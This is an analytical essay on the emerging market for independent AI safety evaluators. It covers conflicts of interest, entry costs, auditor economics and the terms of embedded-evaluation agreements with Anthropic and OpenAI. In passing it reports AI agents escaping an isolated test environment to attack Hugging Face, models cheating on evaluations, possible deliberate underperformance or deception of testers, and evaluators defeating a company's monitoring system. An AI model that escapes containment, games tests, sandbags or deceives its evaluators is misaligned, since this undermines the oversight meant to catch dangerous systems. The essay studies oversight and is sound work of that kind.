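The funding boom began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September proposing that frontier developers embed outside evaluators, an idea that soon attracted political support. Vals AI had announced its funding on 13 August and METR on 14 August, so neither the essay nor the support that followed can explain why their backers committed the money.

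Those backers seem to have been responding to progress in AI. 8VC, a venture firm, led Vals AI's first funding round. Its *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* says the startup's founders expected independent measurement to become more valuable as models became more capable. The firm also says that businesses in regulated industries rely on the startup's results. METR instead told its donors that it wanted to study whether developers might lose control of their systems.

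Safety evaluation became more urgent in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR says it took no payment. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI looked to small groups such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

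Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should model themselves on larger, established industries.

The White House wanted the industry to police itself, and few people expected Congress to act soon. According to Curi, this started a race to become the trusted evaluators. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top developers, which gave established contractors and startups an opening. These entrants were preparing to offer audits even though there was no agreed standard for a rigorous one.

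Most of the money went to existing organisations. METR, Vals AI, Gray Swan and LMArena all had some track record before 2026. Their growth added capacity but did much less to increase the number of auditors a developer or government could choose from.

### Is the field too close to the developers?

Many evaluators have friends, former colleagues or relatives at the companies they assess. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR recently hired an employee from Anthropic, and had earlier hired a data scientist from OpenAI. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some lab staff.

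Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. He argues that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had ended. METR's *Why donate?* also says that METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. AI companies and safety officials defend the wider field by arguing that AI research has always been a small community and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging what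 its models can do.

These answers address part of the objection. Refusing developers' money removes one reason to go easy on them, but an evaluator may still hesitate to embarrass a friend or a former employer. Ordinary audit practice would keep that person off the assignment. An organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff can exclude evaluators who are married to someone at the developer or recently worked there, but it would struggle to exclude everyone who has a friend there.

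Critics have also questioned the source of METR's donations. In September, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through his foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, while Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that they did not go to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters names neither the foundation nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". The donation rule on its website mentions employees of frontier companies but not shareholders, so it would not settle the matter.

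METR's published work is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. METR reported that a staff member had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring systems with modest effort, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on evaluations. But outsiders cannot know what a less connected team would have found, or how bluntly it would have written. A less connected team can also have a financial tie to the developer. Anthropic pays Faculty, for example, which may have fewer friends there than METR has.

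## What does it cost to enter, and can an auditor work without the developer's consent?

New auditors with fewer ties to the developers would answer part of that criticism, but they would have to spend heavily before publishing a first report. Some of this spending is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many audits a firm carries out, and some is also sunk, meaning the firm cannot get it back if it leaves the market. An outsider can avoid much of the expense by testing models without asking the developer, but will learn less.

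### What a new auditor has to pay for

Staff are probably the largest expense. Brundage's institute, AVERI, provides a rough guide. If AVERI's $7.5 million covers two years' work by 14 people, each costs about $270,000 a year, including overheads. People who can break a frontier model's safeguards may cost more. At AVERI's rate, a team of 15 would cost about $4 million a year. Chiodo recommends that an audit team cover every role in the development team, and 15 people might be too few for that.

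Evaluators also have to pay for computing power. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per run, but testing one frontier model on a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. An auditor who wants to measure a model's best performance may have to pay to test several setups.

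Longer tests cost more to run. Redwood Research reports that the computing cost per task has risen sharply because models now complete longer tasks. For tasks that a model completes half the time, Redwood estimates that running the model costs roughly 3% of what a human would cost. At that rate, a task that takes $5,000 of an engineer's time costs about $150 to run once, and an auditor may want to run it dozens of times. These sums are still small compared with salaries, though a new evaluator may not get the free tokens that METR does.

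Building the tests takes skilled labour. METR hired programmers to do the tasks in its test suite and timed them, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, took them about eight hours. Tests also become outdated as models improve. GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take a human about two seconds, whereas GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours. After evaluating GPT-5, METR warned that its approach would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models. An outdated suite has little resale value, so the auditor can't recover the money spent on it and soon has to pay for new tests.

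The cost of secure premises depends on the assurance level. An auditor at AAL-1 can do much of its work through a special account, but one at AAL-2 handles training logs and decision records that competitors would like to see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then need a smaller secure space of its own, but would have to do that reading in a building the developer controls.

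Liability costs are harder to estimate. If an auditor passes a model that later contributes to a disaster, the victims may sue the auditor as well as the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. A small auditor may struggle to find affordable insurance, while a large consultancy can bear more of the risk itself.

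An auditor also needs a reputation, because readers who cannot judge an audit directly have to judge the auditor by its record. METR has published model evaluations since March 2023. A new firm could hire some of METR's staff and copy its methods, but it would still lack that record.

| Cost | If the auditor leaves the market | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Salaries stop; spending on recruitment and training is lost | Every year |
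| Computing power | The auditor simply stops buying it | With every audit, and more for longer tasks |
| Test suites | Mostly lost | Whenever models outgrow the tests |
| Secure premises | Partly recoverable through sale or subletting | Rent and upkeep every year |
| Liability cover | Premiums eventually stop, but old audits can still lead to claims | Every year |
| Reputation | Lost | Built over years, and one bad audit can destroy it |

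### How many auditors can the market support?

In the standard model of free entry, firms keep entering a market until the next one would not expect to cover its fixed costs. Suppose developers buy A audits a year at a fee of P. Each audit costs c to carry out, and each auditor has yearly fixed costs of F. If the auditors share the work equally, the market can support the largest number of auditors, N, for which:

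A × (P − c) / N ≥ F

In an illustrative market, five developers each buy two audits a year at $3 million per audit. Each audit costs $1.8 million to carry out, leaving a margin of $1.2 million, or $12 million across the ten audits. Each auditor has fixed costs of $4 million a year, so the market supports three auditors.

Those three firms would barely survive. Ten audits don't divide evenly among them, so in a given year one firm would do four and the others three each. A firm with three audits would earn a margin of $3.6 million and still lose $400,000.

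Now suppose that competition between them cuts the fee to $2.4 million. The total margin falls to $6 million, which supports only one auditor, because two would each have a margin of $3 million and fixed costs of $4 million. Once only one auditor is left, it can raise the fee back to $3 million and make a profit of $8 million a year. Other firms might still stay out because they expect their entry to push the fee back down.

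Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, measured this effect without knowing what firms charged. If a town needs twice as many people to support two dentists as to support one, the second dentist has probably not reduced margins. If it needs more than twice as many, either competition has cut margins or the second dentist has higher costs. They applied this test to doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American markets.

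In a version of Bresnahan and Reiss's estimates that gives all firms the same fixed costs, two doctors' practices needed 56% more people per practice than a single one did. A third practice raised the requirement per practice by another 11%, and a fourth by 2%. For plumbers, the number of firms made almost no difference to how many people each firm needed. Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that nearly all the change in competition comes with the second or third firm. In one trade for which they had prices, prices fell with the second and third entrants, then levelled off above those in a competitive city market.

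Small-town doctors are not much like AI auditors, but their figures can be used to check the example. At a fee of $3 million, an auditor needs 3.3 audits a year to break even. If competition raised this break-even number by 56%, as it did for doctors, two auditors would need 5.2 audits each, or 10.4 in total. Ten audits a year would still be slightly too few to support a second auditor, but 11 would be enough.

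The evidence also suggests that fees could become fairly competitive with two or three auditors. But each specialty would need its own two or three auditors, and the ten audits in the example might have to support several specialties.

Donors pay METR's fixed costs and it charges developers nothing, so this model does not apply to it. It can operate in a market too small for a commercial auditor, but its free audits can also leave less paid work for commercial auditors. If a donor-funded evaluator did three of the ten audits for free, the remaining seven would produce a margin of $8.4 million at the original fee, enough for two commercial auditors instead of three.

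### Would more demand bring more auditors?

The next table shows what would happen if the number of developers doubled or if auditors shared their test suites. It assumes that sharing halves each auditor's fixed costs, which is optimistic because most of those costs are probably salaries.

| Situation | Audits a year | Fee ($m) | Fixed costs per auditor ($m) | Total margin ($m) | Auditors supported |
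|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 3.0 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Rivalry cuts the fee | 10 | 2.4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Lower fee, ten developers | 20 | 2.4 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Lower fee, shared tests | 10 | 2.4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Lower fee, ten developers and shared tests | 20 | 2.4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Lower fee, ten developers, auditors spend twice as much | 20 | 2.4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Sharing tests may be easier to arrange than doubling the number of frontier developers, but auditors who use the same tests will miss the same problems, and a leak would spoil every auditor's results. Auditors would also compete more on price. If the fee fell further, to $2.1 million, ten audits would support only one auditor even with shared tests.

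The last row of the table illustrates an argument from Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which draws on studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) explains the theory. In some industries, every entrant must pay roughly the same amount, such as the cost of a small factory, and the market has room for more firms as it grows. In others, firms can win customers by spending more on advertising or research. A bigger market then gives each firm a reason to spend more, and those that cannot keep up drop out. A few firms keep a substantial share of the market however large it becomes.

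Ellickson tested this on American food shops. Supermarkets compete by offering a wider choice of products, which requires large stores. He estimated that even in the biggest markets, the top four chains' minimum share of supermarket sales was more than 30%. For small grocery stores, which compete mostly on location, that minimum was below 10%. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* (2007), he later found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each of 51 regional markets, regardless of market size. Larger markets had more firms, but the extra ones ran low-quality stores.

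AI auditing could develop in a similar way, with a few large firms that can afford the best tests and many small ones that do simpler checks, but only if better tests won an auditor more work. If developers preferred the cheapest or most lenient auditor, spending more on tests would be pointless, and the market might support more auditors doing shallower work. The number of auditors would therefore be a poor measure of how well the market is working.

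### Could the threat of entry be enough?

A single auditor might keep its fees low if it feared that a rival could enter the market at any time. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, summarises the theory behind this idea, which he developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. In a perfectly contestable market, a new firm can produce as cheaply as the existing one, customers think its product is just as good, and it can recover all its entry costs when it leaves. If the existing firm makes an excess profit, a rival can enter, undercut it, and leave with the proceeds before prices change. The threat of this "hit-and-run entry", as Baumol calls it, prevents even a monopolist from making more than a normal profit.

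In the example, a rival could offer audits at $2.9 million and win all ten before the existing auditor responded. It would earn $11 million in margins, pay $4 million in fixed costs and leave the market with a $7 million profit. But if no developer would hire the rival until it had spent $10 million on building tests and a reputation, one year's profit would not repay that money, and the fee would probably fall before a second year. The existing auditor could then keep charging $3 million with little risk that a rival would enter.

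Baumol himself says that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". The small-town evidence also suggests that the threat of entry is not enough, because the possibility of a second doctor did not keep margins down. Consultancies probably come closest to hit-and-run entry in AI auditing, since Faculty or Booz Allen could move its people to other work if it gave up frontier audits. But a well-known consultancy may still lack a record of finding problems in frontier models.

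### What an uninvited tester can find

A firm can test models that are already public without waiting for a developer to hire it. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 12 as partnerships and three as having "no company involvement". All three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish model weights. The latest was in June 2025.

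METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes two evaluations of the reasoning model R1, which METR ran on a copy hosted by another company. R1 performed at about the level of frontier models from September 2024 on general autonomous tasks, and overall it was only marginally better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. DeepSeek had no contract with METR that would have let it delay the report or remove passages, but METR could not inspect DeepSeek's training records or interview its staff.

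Auditors can examine a model much more deeply with open weights than through a public interface. Anyone with enough computing power can study the model's internals, retrain it or try to strip out its safeguards. With a closed model, an uninvited tester has only black-box access, which is enough to find a jailbreak but not to check company practices. Black-box access is also of limited use for measuring dangerous capabilities, because a low score may reflect safeguards that blocked the test rather than the model's ability.

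An ordinary account has the advantage that nobody has told the developer or the model about the audit. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors should observe a model when it has not detected a test, and Transluce's findings on how models respond to different users support him. Transluce's leader, Steinhardt, is less convinced by having humans review random interactions, which he says does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

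METR's work on GPT-5 shows what an evaluator can gain from the developer's cooperation. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases in which the model had cheated. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which METR says made it more confident that its results were not misleading. METR had to trust these answers, but a tester working without OpenAI's consent would not have received any.

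Brundage and colleagues expect public testing to become less informative over time. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, or sell versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. They may publish less about certain risks to avoid helping criminals. Systems in which several models work together will be harder to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive testers or deliberately do badly in tests. Outsiders could still find jailbreaks in public products, but a good result from such tests would be weaker evidence of the developer's overall safety.

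### Account bans and safe harbours

Uninvited testers also risk breaking the developer's rules. A serious test of safeguards involves requesting things the terms of service forbid, which can look to the developer much like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A ban would especially hurt a small evaluator that needs continued access to the developer's models.

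*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper's survey of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The summary also says that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws.

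Some developers had already invited outsiders to apply for early access or given researchers free computing credits. Longpre and colleagues call these useful first steps, but the companies still chose who took part. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts and may also worry about hurting their chances of being hired by the companies. A safe harbour could ease the fear of losing accounts, but probably not the worry about jobs.

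The idea comes from computer security, where rules for reporting flaws are better established. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a security company that connects businesses with outside hackers, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It gives companies a standard way to authorise AI testing and offer testers legal protection. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on earlier efforts, including a US Justice Department policy on good-faith security research. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how that policy applies to AI.

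HackerOne stands to gain from more outside testing. Its framework helps only researchers who test the systems of companies that have adopted it. In the same month, Brundage and colleagues were still calling on policymakers and developers to introduce safe harbours. They want these to protect only auditors who follow established best practices, so that they don't excuse careless or harmful work.

Safe harbours would make uninvited testing less risky, but someone other than the developer would still have to pay for it. The cost can be modest. The $1.8 million for one audit in the example would pay for 45 exercises on the scale of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's. Uninvited tests could also expose careless auditors. If an auditor reports finding no way past a model's safeguards, and a student with an ordinary account finds one the following week, readers will have reason to doubt both the auditor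 and the developer.

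## What can a few large developers demand of their auditors?

Unlike an uninvited tester, an auditor who wants to read training logs or question staff needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions to it. Economists call a customer's ability to dictate terms to its suppliers buyer power. It usually affects the price. For example, a supermarket chain that buys most of a farm's crop can insist on a discount. A frontier developer also controls the evidence its auditor needs. METR charges developers nothing, so they cannot cut its fee, but any of them could end its access.

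### How a developer can limit an audit

A developer can refuse to let evaluators in. Refusing all of them would now embarrass Anthropic and OpenAI, because both have publicly pledged to admit evaluators. They can still turn down a particular evaluator, since they choose who does the work.

A developer can also let an evaluator in but narrow what it assesses. In October 2026, METR proposed a broad assessment of the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. OpenAI agreed to an assessment the following month, but said in a footnote that it would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The first phase covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), so METR could find nothing wrong with that run and still know little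 about the others.

Time limits can weaken an audit even when access is broad. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site at OpenAI, then six in total after the company invited them back twice. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers.

Many contracts also give the developer some control over publication. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. If approval is slow, a finding can be out of date by the time it is published. A milder form of control is the right to redact passages from a report before publication. OpenAI had this right in the summer exercise in which METR and Redwood Research tried to defeat its monitoring system. OpenAI received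 a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Finally, the developer can decline to renew the arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may be writing up its findings while it negotiates for better access, which would give it a reason to be cautious even if OpenAI never links the two.

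Evaluators have some bargaining power too, though well-known ones have more than new ones. A developer that drove METR away would struggle to replace it, and journalists would want to know why METR had left.

### How many clients does an honest auditor need?

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave a reason to expect large auditors to resist pressure from clients. An auditor that already knows a company's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can expect to earn more than its costs from each client it keeps. If it is caught hiding a problem for one client, it could lose those earnings from all the others. An auditor with many clients therefore risks more by covering up for one of them, and it depends less on keeping any single client.

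In a simple version of this argument, an auditor has N clients, each worth V in future profit. If it reports a problem at one client, that client leaves. If it suppresses the finding, it keeps the client, but with probability q people discover the cover-up and all N clients leave.

Cost of honesty = V

Expected cost of suppression = q × N × V

Honesty pays when q × N × V ≥ V, or q ≥ 1/N

An auditor with 100 clients does better by being honest if the chance that dishonesty is discovered is at least 1%. With four clients, the chance has to be at least 25%. Frontier evaluators have much closer to four clients than 100, and their dishonesty may be unlikely to be discovered because severe failures are rare.

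The clients may also differ in size. If one client accounts for a share s of the auditor's business, honesty about that client pays only when q, the chance of discovery, is at least s. Of METR's eight listed company assessments, six were of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. If each assessment is worth the same to METR, honesty about Anthropic pays only when the chance of discovery is at least 75%, compared with 25% for OpenAI.

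The next table changes the other assumptions one at a time.

| What happens | Chance of discovery needed with 4 clients | With 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty loses one client; an exposed cover-up loses all of them | 25% | 1% |
| The offended client leaves only one time in five | 5% | 0.2% |
| Honesty also scares away a second client | 50% | 2% |
| An exposed cover-up loses only half the clients | 50% | 2% |
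| An exposed cover-up loses no clients | Honesty never pays | Honesty never pays |

Judging by the second row, a contract that the developer cannot easily cancel would help a great deal. The third row may be realistic for frontier AI, because other developers will also read a damaging report and may decide not to give that evaluator access.

The last two rows concern the argument's weakest assumption, that other clients punish leniency. A company that hires an accountant partly to reassure investors has reason to drop one that investors no longer trust. A developer that wants to convince sceptical customers would do the same. But a developer that only wants to say it has been audited might prefer an evaluator known for leniency. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which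 technology executives signed in September. A lenient evaluator could help a developer meet that kind of commitment as well as a strict one could, unless the government or the public checks the quality of the work.

Donors could punish a donor-funded evaluator instead. METR's donors would have little reason to keep paying for independent scrutiny if METR turned out to have hidden a serious finding. That makes METR less dependent on developers than the formula implies. But donors presumably also value METR's ability to see what other outsiders cannot, so METR could also lose some of their support if Anthropic ended its access.

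A consultancy such as Accenture has many clients outside AI, so it should be able to offend one developer more easily. But those clients give it a reason to audit strictly only if they would care about a scandal in a small part of the firm. Its AI business, Faculty, is also becoming closely tied to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

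### From pledges to contracts

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day and said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. It admitted that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the parties would have to negotiate both.

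Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo argues that outsiders could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack by testing the final version of a model, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Others depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in arguing for more access, but its point about timing holds regardless.

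METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. It said evaluators running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

The developers wanted more control than that. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. In a follow-up, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, one unnamed source said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Another said the main difficulty was that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.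 For instance, a developer's training method may be both a valuable secret and the reason its model deceives people.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but evaluators may challenge them in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

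METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will then decide whether to promote it.

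OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's announcement describe two of the agreements in some detail. The agreements with METR and Goodfire are vaguer. The table compares the main terms, with a dash where a term is unclear.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire |
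|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | OpenAI approves each member | – | – |
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks | Two assessments planned | – |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests; many transcripts | Samples of models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model internals and training runs |
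| Interviews | Embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | – | – |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
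| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | – | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Conflicts of interest | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess | – | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts | METR's own policy is to disclose conflicts it cannot remove | – |
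| Disputes | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and say publicly if limits affected its conclusions | – | – |

The rules for publication are probably the biggest difference for readers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. OpenAI cannot veto Transluce's report either, but Transluce cannot publish results from internal-only models. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise from models in internal use. Transluce could test an unreleased model, find that it deceives its users, and be unable to say so publicly until OpenAI released it.

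Apollo faces a different restriction. If an employee tells its team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of this rule. The rule makes some sense because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. But an employee who says managers ignored a warning may have no documents to prove it, and Apollo might then need OpenAI to confirm a story that embarrasses it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

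OpenAI's power to approve members of Transluce's team also has a reasonable purpose. According to the announcement, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, and few companies would let a stranger read their source code without such checks. It would be worrying if OpenAI used these grounds to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI turned down, but its announcement includes no similar promise about rejected staff.

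Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep a bad result entirely to themselves. The committee oversees those managers, but it is part of OpenAI's parent foundation, and customers and insurers will have to rely on it to act on anything the public version omits.

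Goodfire's role is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer their expertise. Its researchers will look inside models to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns part of Goodfire, which is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Goodfire may still do excellent technical work, but that work should not count as an independent audit.

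Anthropic has not fully met its own standard either. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Yet Anthropic pays Faculty, and METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on its hardware. An embedded auditor has to have some operational dependence on the company, because otherwise it would take the company's secrets away on its own computers.

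### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers say OpenAI has not given its assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the most specific criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says each assessor has access to only a narrow set of things, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

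Von Arx argues that employees alert outside researchers to things they have overlooked. Evaluators can ask for a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and people often learn of one from a passing remark or an old message thread. Approved interviews are less likely to reveal things evaluators didn't know to ask about. Employees may also hold back if they know that their employer has chosen whom the evaluators can meet.

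OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's announcement says the resources available, depending on what each evaluation needs, include source code, training data and monitoring systems, which most earlier evaluators could not see.

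None of this amounts to employee-like access, though. The clearest evidence is that Transluce, which has agreed to the terms and has little reason to play them down, says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mother Jones reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies, but the magazine's criticism rests mainly on terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published.

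Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord but not Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He welcomes the pilots and approves of the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord and not the pledge. His judgment seems fair for the first phase, though OpenAI could still keep the pledge if the follow-up assessments in 2027 give evaluators much more freedom.

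NDTV reports that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, and that these evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights than METR. If METR and Anthropic fell out, no other evaluator would currently have enough access to take over.

### When is secrecy justified?

Developers have secrets worth protecting, such as how much computing power they use, which Anthropic calls commercially sensitive. Publishing a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could also be dangerous.

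Embedding evaluators also creates new risks of leaks. METR, for example, has staff inside Anthropic and is preparing to assess OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that AI companies have worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This could happen without bad faith, because people cannot easily forget a clever training method once they have seen it.

Some precautions protect secrets without affecting what the evaluator can conclude. During the summer exercise, OpenAI accompanied both evaluators on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. A developer could also temporarily bar an evaluator's staff from working on a competitor. These rules make the work slower and more awkward, but the evaluator can still publish an unfavorable result. Redactions need tighter limits because they can keep such a result out of the published report.

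An honest developer should want those limits too, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that 30 out of 100 audits find damaging evidence. Reports in both groups contain a genuine secret 20% of the time, and developers always redact those. That affects 6 damaging reports and 14 others. Now suppose that developers also redact half of the remaining 24 damaging reports just to avoid embarrassment. The totals are then:

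| | Damaging evidence | No damaging evidence | Share damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report has redactions | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Report has no redactions | 12 | 56 | 18% |
| All reports | 30 | 70 | 30% |

A sensible reader would conclude that a developer who redacted a report was probably hiding something damaging. That suspicion would also fall on the 14 developers who were only protecting secrets. If a rule stopped developers from redacting out of embarrassment, 6 of the 20 redacted reports would involve damaging evidence. This is 30%, the same as for all reports, so readers would have no reason to treat a redaction as a bad sign.

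Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to enforce because most unfavourable findings about an AI system also involve confidential information, which OpenAI could cite as the reason for a redaction. Much therefore depends on whether the evaluator can tell readers what kind of material is missing and how much it mattered.

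Evaluators have told readers before whether important evidence was redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside four developers, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can therefore conclude that the published evidence is nearly complete. METR was not free to make such a statement about the summer exercise at OpenAI, although it and Redwood said they expected more openness in future. Apollo and Transluce can both publicly describe the limits on their work, which is an improvement on METR's terms at OpenAI.

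### The first reports

The results of the summer exercise came out on 22 October, more than two months after it ended. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The agreement predated both September pledges, so its terms show what OpenAI would accept without pressure from them.

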